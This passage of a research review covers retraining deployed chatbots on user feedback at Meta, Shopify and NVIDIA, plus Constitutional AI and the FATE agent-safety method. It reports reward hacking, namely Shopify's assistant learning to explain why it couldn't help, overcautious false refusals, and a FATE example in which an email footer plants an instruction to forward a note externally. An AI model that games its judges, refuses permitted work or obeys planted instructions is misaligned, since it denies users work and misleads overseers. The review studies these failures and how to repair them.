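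The reward model then labelled replies across the deployment data, including the great majority that no user had rated. The researchers trained the chatbot to imitate the good replies and used the Cringe loss to train it to avoid the bad ones. The Cringe loss makes each word of a bad reply less probable relative to another word the chatbot was likely to produce. The retrained chatbot wrote new replies, the reward model labelled those too, and the process continued for three rounds.

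In a test on 213 conversations, crowdworkers rated 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's replies as good. The figure rose to 88.7% after one round of training, 90.9% after two and 94.4% after three. Inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. The researchers used only conversations that seemed safe up to that point, so the results do not measure how the chatbot behaved under provocation.

The public also preferred the new version. Users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of its replies, up from 2.12% for the old one, and a thumbs-down to 1.40%, down from 1.63%. They flagged slightly more of its replies as nonsensical or repetitive, although the numbers are small.

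Experiments on a smaller model suggest that the reward model was essential. The share of replies that the reward model rated as good rose from 83.3% to 85.1% after training directly on user ratings, and to 90.4% after one round of training on labels from the reward model. The comparison is partly circular because the same model labelled the training data and scored the results, but human evaluations of the full-size chatbot support the same conclusion.

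The team also retrained the safety classifier on labelled conversations from the deployment. Its score for recognising unsafe replies in such conversations rose from 51.4 to 98.4 out of 100. The old classifier was running during the deployment, so users saw only unsafe replies that it had missed. As with OpenAI's tests on hard cases, this selection makes the old version look worse than it would on ordinary traffic. On an older collection of messages that crowdworkers had written to fool a classifier, the score fell from 86.2 to 78.7 after retraining.

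### False and malicious reports

Some users tried to mislead BlenderBot 3 or provoke it into toxic replies. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter of conversations met this definition. Crowdworkers rated 2.4% of the chatbot's replies in adversarial conversations as inappropriate, compared with 0.6% in the others. Conversations with hostile users can therefore be a good source of real failures, even if those users' ratings are suspect.

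Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied how to separate helpful users from trolls. They built a test, SafetyMix, in which simulated users label short messages as safe or unsafe and a small classifier learns from the labels. Each user contributes about ten messages, and half the users are trolls.

Their most effective filter divides the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the rest. If a user's labels disagree with the predictions too often, the filter removes all of that user's data. For everyone else, it removes only the labels that disagree. The table gives the final classifier's error rate with and without this filter, and with a perfect filter that removes only the false labels.

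| What the trolls do | No filter | Filter by user and message | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse 80% of their labels | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 10% | 5% |
| Mark everything safe | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Send only subtly unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 28% | 5% |

With no trolls, the error rate was 4% without the filter and 5% with it. Looking at a user's whole record helped because eight odd labels out of ten suggest a habit, while a single one may be a mistake. The filter made results worse when trolls sent only subtly unsafe messages and labelled them safe. The training data then contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so nothing in it indicated that the labels were false.

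The filter also discards good data. When trolls marked everything unsafe, it removed 97% of the false labels, but more than half of the labels it removed were correct. It could also remove reports from the most useful users, because a report of a new kind of failure can look just like a false one. For example, if a pharmacist kept flagging subtle dosing errors that other users overlooked, a model trained on everyone else's labels would disagree with the pharmacist as it does with trolls.

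For BlenderBot 3x, a version of the filter that removes users entirely raised the accuracy of a reward model trained on user ratings from 80.7% to 82.0%. The gain may have been small because most of the doubtful flags did not come from trolls. Crowdworkers rated as good 50% of the replies that users had flagged as inappropriate in adversarial conversations, and 44% of those flagged in ordinary ones. Honest disagreement would produce this pattern, and removing malicious users would not fix it.

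### How false reports could teach refusal

Users flagged 2,272 of BlenderBot 3's replies as inappropriate, and crowdworkers considered about 1,040 of them good. If Meta had replaced all the flagged replies with refusals, nearly half of the new examples would have taught the chatbot to refuse where its original answer was fine. A reward model trained on the same flags could repeat the error on similar replies.

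None of these studies tested that sequence from false report to refusal. But in safety experiments on the smaller model, Xu and colleagues did show how easily a chatbot can learn to deflect too much. Training on general quality ratings had not made the model safer. In the most adversarial conversations, 59.8% of its replies were safe, compared with 64.2% before. Training it to avoid unsafe replies brought the figure only to 64.8% and often made the model incoherent, perhaps because it had too few examples of what to say instead.

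The researchers then replaced the unsafe replies with a canned message that suggested changing the subject. Safe replies rose to 99.4%, but the chatbot also used the message in harmless conversations, and the share of all replies that the reward model approved fell from 90.4% to 39.7%. The team fixed this by varying the canned message to mention the topic and by adding harmless conversations in which the message was marked as the wrong reply. Safe replies stayed above 99%, and approval returned to 90.4%. The result suggests that a company training on user reports could benefit from adding examples of acceptable requests with a refusal marked as the worse reply.

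User feedback can also push a model towards harmful compliance. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied users' reactions in two large collections of real conversations with language models. They found that users tended to praise a model when it did not refuse an improper request, and that some people used praise to encourage the model while trying to get around its safety training.

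### What carries over to present assistants

Explicit ratings are still scarce, so researchers have looked for other signals. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded mouse movements and gaze from 59 crowdworkers and used them to raise a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. Users' follow-up messages are a more practical source. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, found that users tried again with some feedback or clarification in 26.5% of their messages in a large collection of ChatGPT conversations, and expressed praise in only 1.25%.

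Jin and colleagues, who include two of the BlenderBot researchers, used a general-purpose model instead of training a special reply corrector. They gave the model the bad reply and the user's follow-up, and asked it to write a better reply. They discarded the rewrite if a reward model scored it below the original, and otherwise used the two replies as a preference pair. In a test with simulated users who pointed out errors in mathematical solutions, training on these pairs raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. Shi and colleagues tried similar prompting in 2022 and got worse results than with their trained corrector, but the model they prompted was much weaker.

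The benefit of using the user's complaint to create training examples is less clear. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite replies that users had complained about, with or without the complaint, and trained two smaller models on the results. Using complaints from the ChatGPT conversations raised one model's score on short questions from 5.8 to 6.3 out of 10, but lowered its score on longer, more detailed requests from 51.7 to 31.8. Training on rewritten replies from randomly chosen conversations produced a higher score on those requests, 56.2. The researchers suggest that a model trained to anticipate complaints may follow clear instructions less closely. Leaving information that came after the original reply out of the rewritten one, as the Keeta team does, may avoid some of this harm.

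Ju and colleagues left open whether errors in user feedback would compound over repeated rounds of training. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this with very small language models that practised tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to please a simulated user. In an online shopping task, a separate model selected which attempts to keep based on the shopper's reaction. On the first night, in three of five runs, it misclassified one to three polite goodbyes as approval when shoppers had thanked the assistant for trying but left without buying anything. After training on these failures, the assistant completed almost no purchases and never recovered.

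Kongsilp then built a stricter judge that first checked whether the shopper had given a clear verdict. After two weeks, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 out of 100, close to the 63 the assistant reached when trained on the true outcomes. But the strict judge accepted few examples, and by day 60 those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22. The models were far smaller than today's assistants, and Kongsilp designed both the shoppers and the judge, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other systems.

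Another of Kongsilp's experiments more closely resembles how people use assistants for advice. Simulated customers asked an agent to change bookings or orders but could not see whether it had done so. The judge classified their reactions correctly, yet in 80% of the examples it selected, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. BlenderBot's users could usually tell when a reply was off topic, but someone who gets dangerous advice about sleeping pills and wine may well thank the chatbot because they don't know the advice is dangerous.

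## Product assistants retrained on production traffic: Shopify, Meta and NVIDIA

Shopify, Meta and NVIDIA have each described how they retrained an assistant already in everyday use, and each started from a different part of its traffic. Shopify started with requests its assistant had handled successfully, Meta with conversations that had passed a safety filter, and NVIDIA with answers that users had marked thumbs-down. Each choice left some failures out of the training data.

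### Shopify's log of successes

Shopify sells software for running online shops, and its assistant, Sidekick, helps the shop owners, whom Shopify calls merchants. A planning model interprets each request and passes it to a specialised model. One such model handles customer segmentation by turning a plain-English description of a group of customers into a query in Shopify's own query language.

Shopify fine-tuned an open-source model for this job on tens of thousands of production queries, with identifying details removed. Every query had already passed an evaluation, so the data contained no refusals. The model therefore wrote a query for any request, including impossible ones. Shopify does not store customers' occupations, but if a merchant asked for customers who were doctors, the model wrote a query that matched nobody. The merchant would conclude that none of the shop's customers were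 doctors. The training metrics did not reveal the problem.

Toloka, a data-labelling company, then produced about 600 ordinary examples and 602 refusals. Shopify merged them with the production data and retrained the model, but saw only limited improvement. For some requests, the production log listed a query as the right answer, while Toloka's annotators had marked the same request as impossible.

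### Why conflicting labels hurt

Suppose the same request appears many times in the training data, and a share *a* of the copies has a refusal as the target. If *p* is the probability that the model refuses, fine-tuning tries to minimise

−*a* log *p* − (1 − *a*) log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* = *a*. If one copy in ten is a refusal, the best-fitting model refuses one time in ten. If the system always gives the most probable reply, it never refuses. More training on the same data doesn't help. Shopify had 602 refusals against tens of thousands of successful queries, so the refusals were probably outnumbered wherever the two sets overlapped.

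Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, tested models on their own training examples after fine-tuning. Across ten datasets, the models failed to learn an average of 15.3% of the examples, and inconsistent labels were one of five recurring causes. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports a sharp drop in performance and safety when 10% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect. That experiment tested wrong answers rather than contradictory ones, but when two labels for the same request conflict, at least one is usually wrong.

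Conflicting labels do not always cause much harm. In a Meta experiment reported in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), three annotators judged which of two chatbot replies was more engaging. A reward model trained only on unanimous judgments predicted clear-cut preferences with 70.9% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for one trained on all the judgments, including contradictory ones. Annotators' differences in taste can push labels in either direction and partly cancel out, but Shopify's production labels all erred in the same direction because impossible requests were never marked as impossible in the log. Nie and colleagues caution that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

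### Four judges and a unanimity rule

Shopify used four frontier models (the most capable available) as judges to resolve the conflicts. It gave each judge correctly labelled examples from Toloka's set, then had it assess the whole production corpus. The judges could label a request as ambiguous, needing more context, requiring a feature that didn't exist, or belonging to another specialised model. Shopify insisted that these categories not overlap, because overlap would make the judges disagree unnecessarily.

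Shopify changed a label only if all four judges agreed on both the decision and the reasoning. Otherwise, it dropped the example. The company preferred missing some valid refusals to labeling a legitimate request as impossible.

The segmentation model's evaluation score was 0.619 before it had any refusal data, 0.762 with simple merging, and 0.798 with the curated data. If the three scores are comparable, about four fifths of the gain came from adding refusals, and the rest came from the judges' curation.

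In a manual check, Shopify found a refusal accuracy of 86.3% and a false-positive rate of 4.6%. Suppose this means that the model refused 86.3% of impossible requests and 4.6% of possible ones, and that one request in 20 is impossible. Out of 10,000 requests, the model would correctly refuse about 430 and wrongly refuse about 440. About half its refusals would be mistakes because possible requests far outnumber impossible ones, just as most flags are false alarms when failures are rare.

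The judges each matched Toloka's labels nearly 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong about once in 10,000 cases. Real judges make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three frontier models from different companies, each 91–93% accurate, on choosing the better of two replies. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56. Hossain and colleagues estimate the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information as *n* correlated ones:

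effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Four judges with a correlation of 0.56 would count as about 1.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models from seven families counted as about two independent judges and did not meaningfully outperform its best member. Shopify's judges also learned from the same Toloka examples, and the company acknowledges that they inherit any errors in that set. Adding weaker models can make a panel more diverse. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight models to six frontier ones, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8.

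The unanimity rule keeps examples out of the training data when the judges disagree. These examples are likely to be borderline, and the model probably needs guidance on them most. Shopify recommends sending them to a person, which could bring them back into the training data.

All of these refusals concern impossible requests, not harmful ones. An engineer can look up whether Shopify stores customers' occupations, but not whether a question about sleeping pills and wine comes from someone careless or someone suicidal. Other companies could use the same method for harmful requests, but their labels would probably be less accurate. Shopify's refusal labels can become wrong too, if the company adds the missing feature.

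### When the assistant refuses too much

Sidekick has also had the opposite problem. Shopify's *Building production-ready agentic systems* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in which model judges helped score the assistant's attempts. The model learned to explain why it couldn't help instead of attempting difficult tasks, which Shopify called "opt-out hacking". Shopify had to change both its automatic checks and the judges to stop rewarding this.

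Toloka lists unnecessary refusals as one of two main causes of low quality in the segmentation and analytics models. In one case, the assistant broke down a merchant's transactions by location and payment type, then refused a request to extend the analysis and told the merchant to pick one or the other. Toloka does not say whether the earlier refusal training contributed to such cases.

A newer Shopify pipeline tries to repair failures automatically. A judge scores production conversations, and several frontier models critique the low-scoring ones. Another model combines the critiques into an instruction, which the system inserts before the user's message. The assistant then answers again. If the judge approves the new conversation, it becomes training data. Otherwise, Toloka's annotators correct it.

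The same judge therefore selects the conversations to repair and checks whether the repair worked. A bad reply that it scores highly never reaches the other models or the annotators. Shopify recommends including randomly sampled traffic in the human-labelled data used to calibrate a judge, because hand-picked examples test only the cases a team already knows to look for. Disagreement between people limits this calibration. Shopify raised one judge's agreement with people from 0.02 to 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, compared with 0.69 between people.

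### Meta's character chatbots

Meta's CharacterFlywheel project produced 15 versions of a model for AI characters that users create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested the first seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed the other eight afterwards. The main aim was to increase engagement, so the project provides more evidence about running a repair process than about making a chatbot safe.

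Annotators read conversations from internal testing and user traffic, or chatted with the characters. They ranked alternative replies and rewrote poor ones according to written guidelines. They always noted whether a reply was a false refusal and whether it followed a repetitive template. In separate sessions, annotators mildly challenged a character to see whether it would stick to its description. If both candidate replies broke the description, they wrote a better reply.

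Some of the supervised fine-tuning examples were replies that a reward model had scored highest among several generated candidates. Others came from internal safety work, and the team added examples for particular failures as they arose. The team then used direct preference optimization on a small set of preference pairs, some of them about safety, and finished with reinforcement learning.

Nie and colleagues call the preference training a "small patch for urgent safety and style fixes". It uses stored pairs, whose replies may differ from what the current model would write, so the team relied on reinforcement learning for broader improvement. But they could use a few pairs to address an urgent problem without complicating the rest of the training. They report no test of the patch on its own.

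The chatbot often answered in English when users wrote in Hindi. The team collected these failures from live traffic for fine-tuning and preference training. Correcting the replies alone might not have been enough, because the reward model scored English replies to Hindi prompts higher than Hindi ones, and reinforcement learning could have brought the fault back. The team therefore gathered extra preference pairs to correct the reward model. On a difficult test set, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

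### False refusals by version

A language model judge measured false refusals and instruction violations (replies that break a character's description, for instance by using the wrong tone). The table gives selected results from the report's appendix.

| Version | False refusals, internal traffic | False refusals, user traffic | Instruction violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.6% | not given | not given |
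| 2 | 20.4% | not given | 26.6% |
| 5 | 29.0% | not given | 22.2% |
| 8 | 21.5% | not given | 5.8% |
| 9 | 19.8% | 48.8% | not given |
| 12 | 15.5% | 26.5% | not given |
| 14 | 13.0% | 14.9% | not given |
| 15 | 14.6% | 20.4% | not given |

The main text of the report gives a more favourable account of user traffic than the appendix, with false refusals falling from over 20% to under 5%. The appendix is probably more reliable, because its figures for internal traffic are more precise and match the 25.5% relative improvement stated in the main text.

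The false-refusal rate on internal traffic rose from 17.0% in version 4 to 29.0% in version 5. Nie and colleagues attribute such swings to over-cautious safety tuning, which later versions corrected. They do not publish a rate of safety violations for each version, so readers cannot tell whether the chatbot became more willing to answer harmful requests as false refusals fell.

### What the safety filter removes

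Before annotators see any user traffic, Meta removes conversations that fail its privacy and safety checks. It then prunes near-duplicates and limits any one character to 3% of the sample. The live product also blocks prompts and replies that its classifiers flag as unsafe.

The filter probably hides some false refusals. In an invented example, 10,000 harmless prompts include 1,000 that sound dangerous, such as requests for a murder scene in a detective story. The chatbot wrongly refuses half of those and 10% of the rest, or 1,400 in total (14%). If the filter removes 800 of the dangerous-sounding prompts, 1,000 false refusals remain among 9,200 prompts, or about 11%. Only 100 of them involve dangerous-sounding prompts, the kind the chatbot wrongly refuses most often. Meta draws its test prompts from the same filtered traffic, so its measured rates could be too low for the same reason.

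The filter removes the harmful replies that the classifiers detect and leaves the ones they miss. Annotators may notice some of these, but their regular questions are about engagement, false refusals and templates. Meta used internal safety data to fill the gap, but that data covers only the problems its staff and contractors thought to test. Nie and colleagues do not report the share of conversations removed, so the size of the gap is unknown.

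### The failure of version 12

Meta used reward models to train the chatbot and to compare versions. The win rate is the share of prompts for which a reward model scores the new version's reply higher than the old one's. Meta also ran week-long randomised tests in which some users got the new version and others kept the old one. Engagement breadth measures how regularly people used the chatbot, and depth measures how much they used it if they used it at all.

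| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic, but users did not engage with it more. Nie and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had overfitted to the reward model. A reward model learns from a limited set of replies and can overrate replies unlike them. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to produce those overrated replies. A reward model trained on flagged conversations could fail in the same way.

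The team decided to keep win rates below 65%, with 60% as the ideal, and to treat a large gap between the two measures as a warning. The table supports the second rule better than the first. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, but version 14 exceeded it and was among the most successful. Version 11 had also exceeded it. Version 12 stood out for its low win rate on internal traffic.

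Users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct training target. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common, and often skipped it after a clarifying question, even if the question led to a good answer. Models trained to predict a thumbs-up therefore favoured long answers over questions. A chatbot trained this way might give the user who asks about sleeping pills and wine a long answer without asking how much they have already taken.

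### NVIDIA's thumbs-down ratings

NVIDIA's internal assistant, NVInfo, answers employees' questions about topics such as benefits, company policy and finance. A router sends each question to one of seven specialised components, and another step rephrases it as search terms. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,224 ratings from the first three months, 495 of them thumbs-down. Employees sent about 2,000 queries a week, so they rated roughly 5% of the answers, close to the share for BlenderBot 3.

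The team set out to fix two faults. In 26 of the 495 cases that users rated thumbs-down, the router had chosen the wrong component. For example, it sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. An estimated 16 more cases involved rephrasing errors, such as expanding "RESS" to "Resource Planning" instead of "Real Estate & Site Services". Together, the two faults explain about 8.5% of the thumbs-down ratings. Other counts in the paper are slightly higher, but still put the total at only about a tenth.

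The team used a language model as a judge to find routing errors. It flagged 140 cases, of which 32 were real errors, for a precision of 23%. Shukla and colleagues report that the judge detected routing errors at a rate of 77%, but 77% is the share of its flags that were false alarms.

They added the 32 corrections to 729 other examples, removed duplicates and kept 40% of the data for testing. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) matched the old 70-billion-parameter router's overall accuracy of 96%, but was cheaper and took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26. Without fine-tuning, the small model scored 14%.

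The test also provides little evidence about whether the new router learned the corrections. The other 729 examples were apparently the thumbs-up conversations, which also numbered 729. The old router had presumably handled nearly all of those correctly. A router that got all 729 right and all 32 corrections wrong would score 96%. The team would have needed to score the corrected cases separately. The paper shows the new router handling the vacation question correctly, but that is a single example.

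For rephrasing, a person read 250 of the disliked cases and found ten errors. The team gave four of these to a larger model as examples, and it generated about 5,000 synthetic examples. Accuracy rose from 73.8% with the old model to 77.5% with the new one, and the time for the step fell from 1.9 seconds to 1.1. The test used about 500 of the synthetic examples, so the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The new model had also trained on examples from the same generator, which may have given it an advantage it would not have on employees' real questions.

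Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that so few ratings make the sample biased. They do not report how often employees pressed thumbs-down after the changes.

### Offline scores and live use

A company's report on its own product can establish a good deal, because its engineers can see the logs and training data and have little reason to invent embarrassing details, such as an assistant that could not refuse or a version that failed. But companies choose which projects to publish, so readers can't tell from three published repairs how many similar attempts failed.

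Meta's randomised tests are the strongest evidence in these reports because they compare similar users at the same time. They show that a new version changed engagement over a week. But each version usually combined several changes, as with OpenAI's updates, and higher engagement does not mean fewer harmful replies.

Shopify's refusal results come from offline tests, which can be misleading. Another Shopify model, trained to build automated workflows for merchants, matched the existing system on 300 hand-written test cases. But when Shopify gave it 1% of live traffic, merchants switched on its workflows 35% less often than the existing system's. The test cases had not covered merchants' requests to edit existing workflows, set up emails or just get answers to questions. Shopify closed the gap in two weeks by adding examples of the kinds of requests that failed.

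Shopify's weekly retraining may have recreated the blind spot it found in segmentation. The pipeline selects high-scoring conversations in which the merchant switched on the resulting workflow, and sets low-scoring ones aside for review. If a merchant asks for something the software can't do, the right reply is a refusal, which leaves no workflow to switch on. Unless Shopify adds such refusals from another source, the model will again learn only from requests it could fulfil.

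## Who should write the replacement reply: people or models

Production logs contain many bad replies but rarely the good ones that should have replaced them. To get good replies written, a company can ask experts such as doctors, hire crowdworkers, or use a language model and have a person or another model check its work. Published studies rarely give a price per reply, but some give enough detail to compare the labour involved.

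### Experts

For its October 2025 update on mental health, OpenAI drew on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped with tasks such as writing ideal replies to prompts about mental health, rating replies from different models or advising on the general approach. OpenAI does not say how many replies they wrote or whether it trained the model on them. It could also have used the replies as examples in its written guides or as answer keys for tests.

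Clinicians also judged whether model replies were desirable or undesirable, and they agreed 71–77% of the time. OpenAI calls this fair agreement. How much of it is due to chance depends on what share of replies the clinicians approved, which OpenAI does not report. If they approved half, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54. If they approved 80%, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa only 0.09 to 0.28.

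Clinicians who disagree about whether a reply is acceptable will probably write different replies too. For the question about sleeping pills and wine, one doctor might first ask whether the user is thinking of suicide, while another might find that intrusive and immediately explain the danger to breathing. Either reply is defensible, but a model trained on both would sometimes give one and sometimes the other, as with Shopify's conflicting labels. The clinicians could settle such points in a written guide before they start.

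The main reason to pay experts is that they have knowledge that crowdworkers and models lack. A crowdworker or model without the information that a drug is dangerous with alcohol will leave that warning out, however careful the rewrite.

### Crowdworkers

In *SaFeRDialogues* (Ung, Xu and Boureau, 2021), crowdworkers wrote replies for a chatbot that had just said something offensive. The researchers started with 7,049 conversation excerpts, each ending in an unsafe remark. One group of workers wrote a complaint about the remark, and another wrote a polite response to the complaint. Three more workers judged whether the response would make the conversation more civil. The researchers kept a response if at least two of the three said yes, which left 7,881 of 11,246, or 70%.

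Each usable response therefore took about 1.4 writing attempts and 4.3 judgements, besides writing and checking the complaints. Ajayi, Negi and colleagues (2024) call crowdsourcing expensive and time-consuming in *Using Information Retrieval Techniques to Automatically Repurpose Existing Dialogue Datasets*, and propose an automatic method for revising unsafe replies in existing datasets.

The 70% survival rate comes from a fairly easy task. The workers wrote apologies to follow an unsafe remark, rather than better replies to replace it, and needed no special knowledge. Even so, the checkers' agreement was only 0.446 on Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), so they probably rejected some good responses and kept some poor ones. All the workers were in the United States, and Ung and colleagues note that people elsewhere may disagree about what is unsafe or gracious.

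Training on these responses raised the share of complaints that the chatbot answered with an apology from 19% to about 90%. But five stock replies, all beginning "I'm sorry, I", made up 85% of its output, while that phrase appeared in only 2% of the workers' own responses. The researchers attribute some of the repetition to the chatbot's method of selecting words. The chatbot could also misidentify who was at fault. When a user remarked that denying women the vote was sexist, the chatbot apologised as if the user had accused it.

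One of the team's tests shows how a chatbot can learn an unintended cue from replacement replies. To preserve the chatbot's general ability, the researchers mixed the apologies with ordinary small talk. In a test version, only the small talk came with short descriptions of the speakers. That chatbot said "sorry" in 25% of its replies in ordinary conversations without descriptions, and only 40% of those replies fitted the context. It had apparently learned to apologise whenever the description was missing.

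### Model drafts that people check

Choosing between drafts takes less work than writing from scratch. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how annotators at OpenAI worked with model drafts for about 5,900 training prompts, some harmful and some acceptable. For each prompt, the annotator had a model generate four replies, rated them from 1 to 7, and then supplied an ideal reply by copying a draft or writing a new one. These annotators had several months' experience with similar prompts and rules.

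Mu and colleagues explain that annotators may fall back on personal biases when their instructions leave a point open. In one of the team's experiments, some annotators ranking replies about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Correcting such a problem afterwards often means relabelling the data or collecting more.

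A model can have the same bias. In the paper, a model with no safety examples in its fine-tuning data also gives a US hotline number in a sample reply to a suicidal user. A written rule addresses this more directly than changing who writes the reply. Under the team's rules, replies in self-harm conversations should gently encourage the user to seek help without listing specific resources. A sample reply that OpenAI published in 2025 instead gives 988 as the number to use if the user is in the US.

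The annotators' data also had too few refusals marked bad, which could not be seen from any single rating. After the first training run, the model refused every acceptable request in the test set. The annotators were told to collect varied replies, but not how often to include a bad refusal. Only a third of the acceptable prompts had one, and the data contained three times as many refusals marked good as refusals marked bad. The safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training set, but the imbalance was still enough to cause the model's refusals. The researchers fixed it by adding a low-rated refusal to every acceptable prompt, much as the BlenderBot team had done with its canned message.

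### Constitutional AI: a model revises its own replies

Anthropic's researchers had seen a related problem with human feedback. Their crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. Once it had met an objectionable request, it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human labels for harm with a list of about ten principles and had the model correct itself:

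1. The researchers give the model a prompt that crowdworkers wrote to provoke a harmful reply. In one example, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. An added instruction asks the model to identify what is harmful about its reply. It answers that the break-in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. A second instruction asks for a rewrite without the harmful content. The new reply advises against the break-in and warns of legal trouble.
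4. The model repeats the critique and revision several times, each time with a principle drawn at random from the list.
5. The researchers fine-tune a model on the original prompt and the final revision, leaving out the critiques.

No person checks the individual revisions. In a second stage, a model also compares pairs of replies against the principles, and its choices help train the preference model used to guide reinforcement learning. The method therefore needs almost no human labels for harmful content, where earlier methods typically used tens of thousands.

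Bai and colleagues found that replies became less harmful with each revision, and that writing a critique first worked better than revising directly. Crowdworkers preferred the final model to models trained on human labels for harm. The researchers had told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, and the method aimed to make replies less evasive.

Both this team and the OpenAI team generated their replies with models trained only to be helpful. A model with full safety training might decline to rewrite a harmful reply or to produce the bad examples that a preference pair needs. Mu and colleagues do not measure how often this happens, but for a company without a helpful-only model, the most serious flagged conversations may be the hardest to repair automatically.

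Self-critique works only if the model can identify the fault when asked. It probably can for a wifi break-in. For the pill question, a model that treats a glass of wine as making little difference may criticise its reply for sounding too casual and leave the dose unchanged.

### FATE: a verifier filters the repairs

*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) adds an independent check to self-correction. Its method, FATE, trains agents, which are models that use tools such as email and calendars to carry out tasks. An agent can do harm before it writes its final reply, so FATE repairs the whole sequence of actions.

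In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to find an email from a travel coordinator and add the arrival time to a project note. The email's footer contains a planted instruction to forward the note to an outside address, and the agent prepares to do so. A verifier scores this attempt on four measures from 0 to 1, giving it 0 for security, 0.25 for usefulness, 1 for avoiding needless refusal and 0.4 for proper use of tools.

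The same model then receives the task, its failed attempt and the verifier's feedback, and writes eight possible repairs. For each one, the verifier resets the test environment, runs the repair and scores it. Selection takes three steps:

1. Discard any repair that falls below a minimum score for usefulness, needless refusal or use of tools. For a legitimate task with a planted instruction, the minimums are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, so a repair that simply refuses the task fails.
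2. Discard any repair if another is at least as good on all four measures and better on one. The remaining repairs form what economists call a Pareto front.
3. Rank the rest by a combined score.

With *z* for the score on each measure, *w* for its weight and *λ* for the strength of a penalty, the combined score is

Σ *wz* − *λ* max[*w*(1 − *z*)].

The first part is a weighted total. The second subtracts a penalty for the largest weighted shortfall, so strengths elsewhere can't easily make up for one serious weakness. In the travel example, the chosen repair adds the arrival time to the note and sends nothing.

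The model trains on the chosen repairs by supervised fine-tuning. It then writes new repairs during reinforcement learning, with the combined score as the reward. The updated model makes different mistakes, so the process repeats with those. The main experiments used two rounds.

The table shows results for an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters on test tasks kept out of training. The first two result columns cover legitimate tasks with planted instructions, and the last two cover harmful requests.

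| Training examples | Followed planted instruction | Completed the user's task | Complied with harmful request | Refused harmful request properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% | 15.6% |
| Failed attempts, unrepaired | 83.4% | 10.8% | 75.0% | 12.5% |
| Own repairs, unfiltered | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| Own repairs, chosen for security only | 55.2% | 28.6% | 14.1% | 70.3% |
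| Repairs by a stronger outside model | 56.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% | 73.4% |
| Full FATE | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% | 81.2% |

Even unfiltered repairs produced about three quarters of the fall in harmful compliance. The filter mattered more for usefulness. Choosing repairs for security alone gave nearly the same protection as full FATE, but the agent completed far fewer user tasks. FATE raised the success rate on tasks with no attack from 74.2% to 83.6%, so the agent had not become safer by refusing tasks.

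FATE's abstract overstates its advantage over other methods. It reports a 33.5% reduction in successful attacks and an 82.6% reduction in harmful compliance "compared with strong baselines", but both figures compare FATE with the untrained model. Attacks using planted instructions succeeded 54.0% of the time with FATE and 55.2% with the best rival method, a filter on the agent's tools. The difference was larger for harmful requests. The agent complied with 12.5% of them with FATE and 28.1% with Reflexion, a method that gives the agent notes on its past failures.

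FATE needs no experts to write repairs, but it needs many attempts and checks. Harmful compliance was 34.4% with one candidate repair per failure and 11.7% with sixteen, which was only slightly lower than with eight. JUICER's reply corrector also relied on generating many candidates, though its classifier had much less information to work with than FATE's verifier. Software can check whether an agent sent an email, but it can't test whether a piece of medical advice would harm the user. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier's errors can pass into the training data, and that a weak model may fail to produce any good repair.

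### Why a model's own wording may be easier to learn

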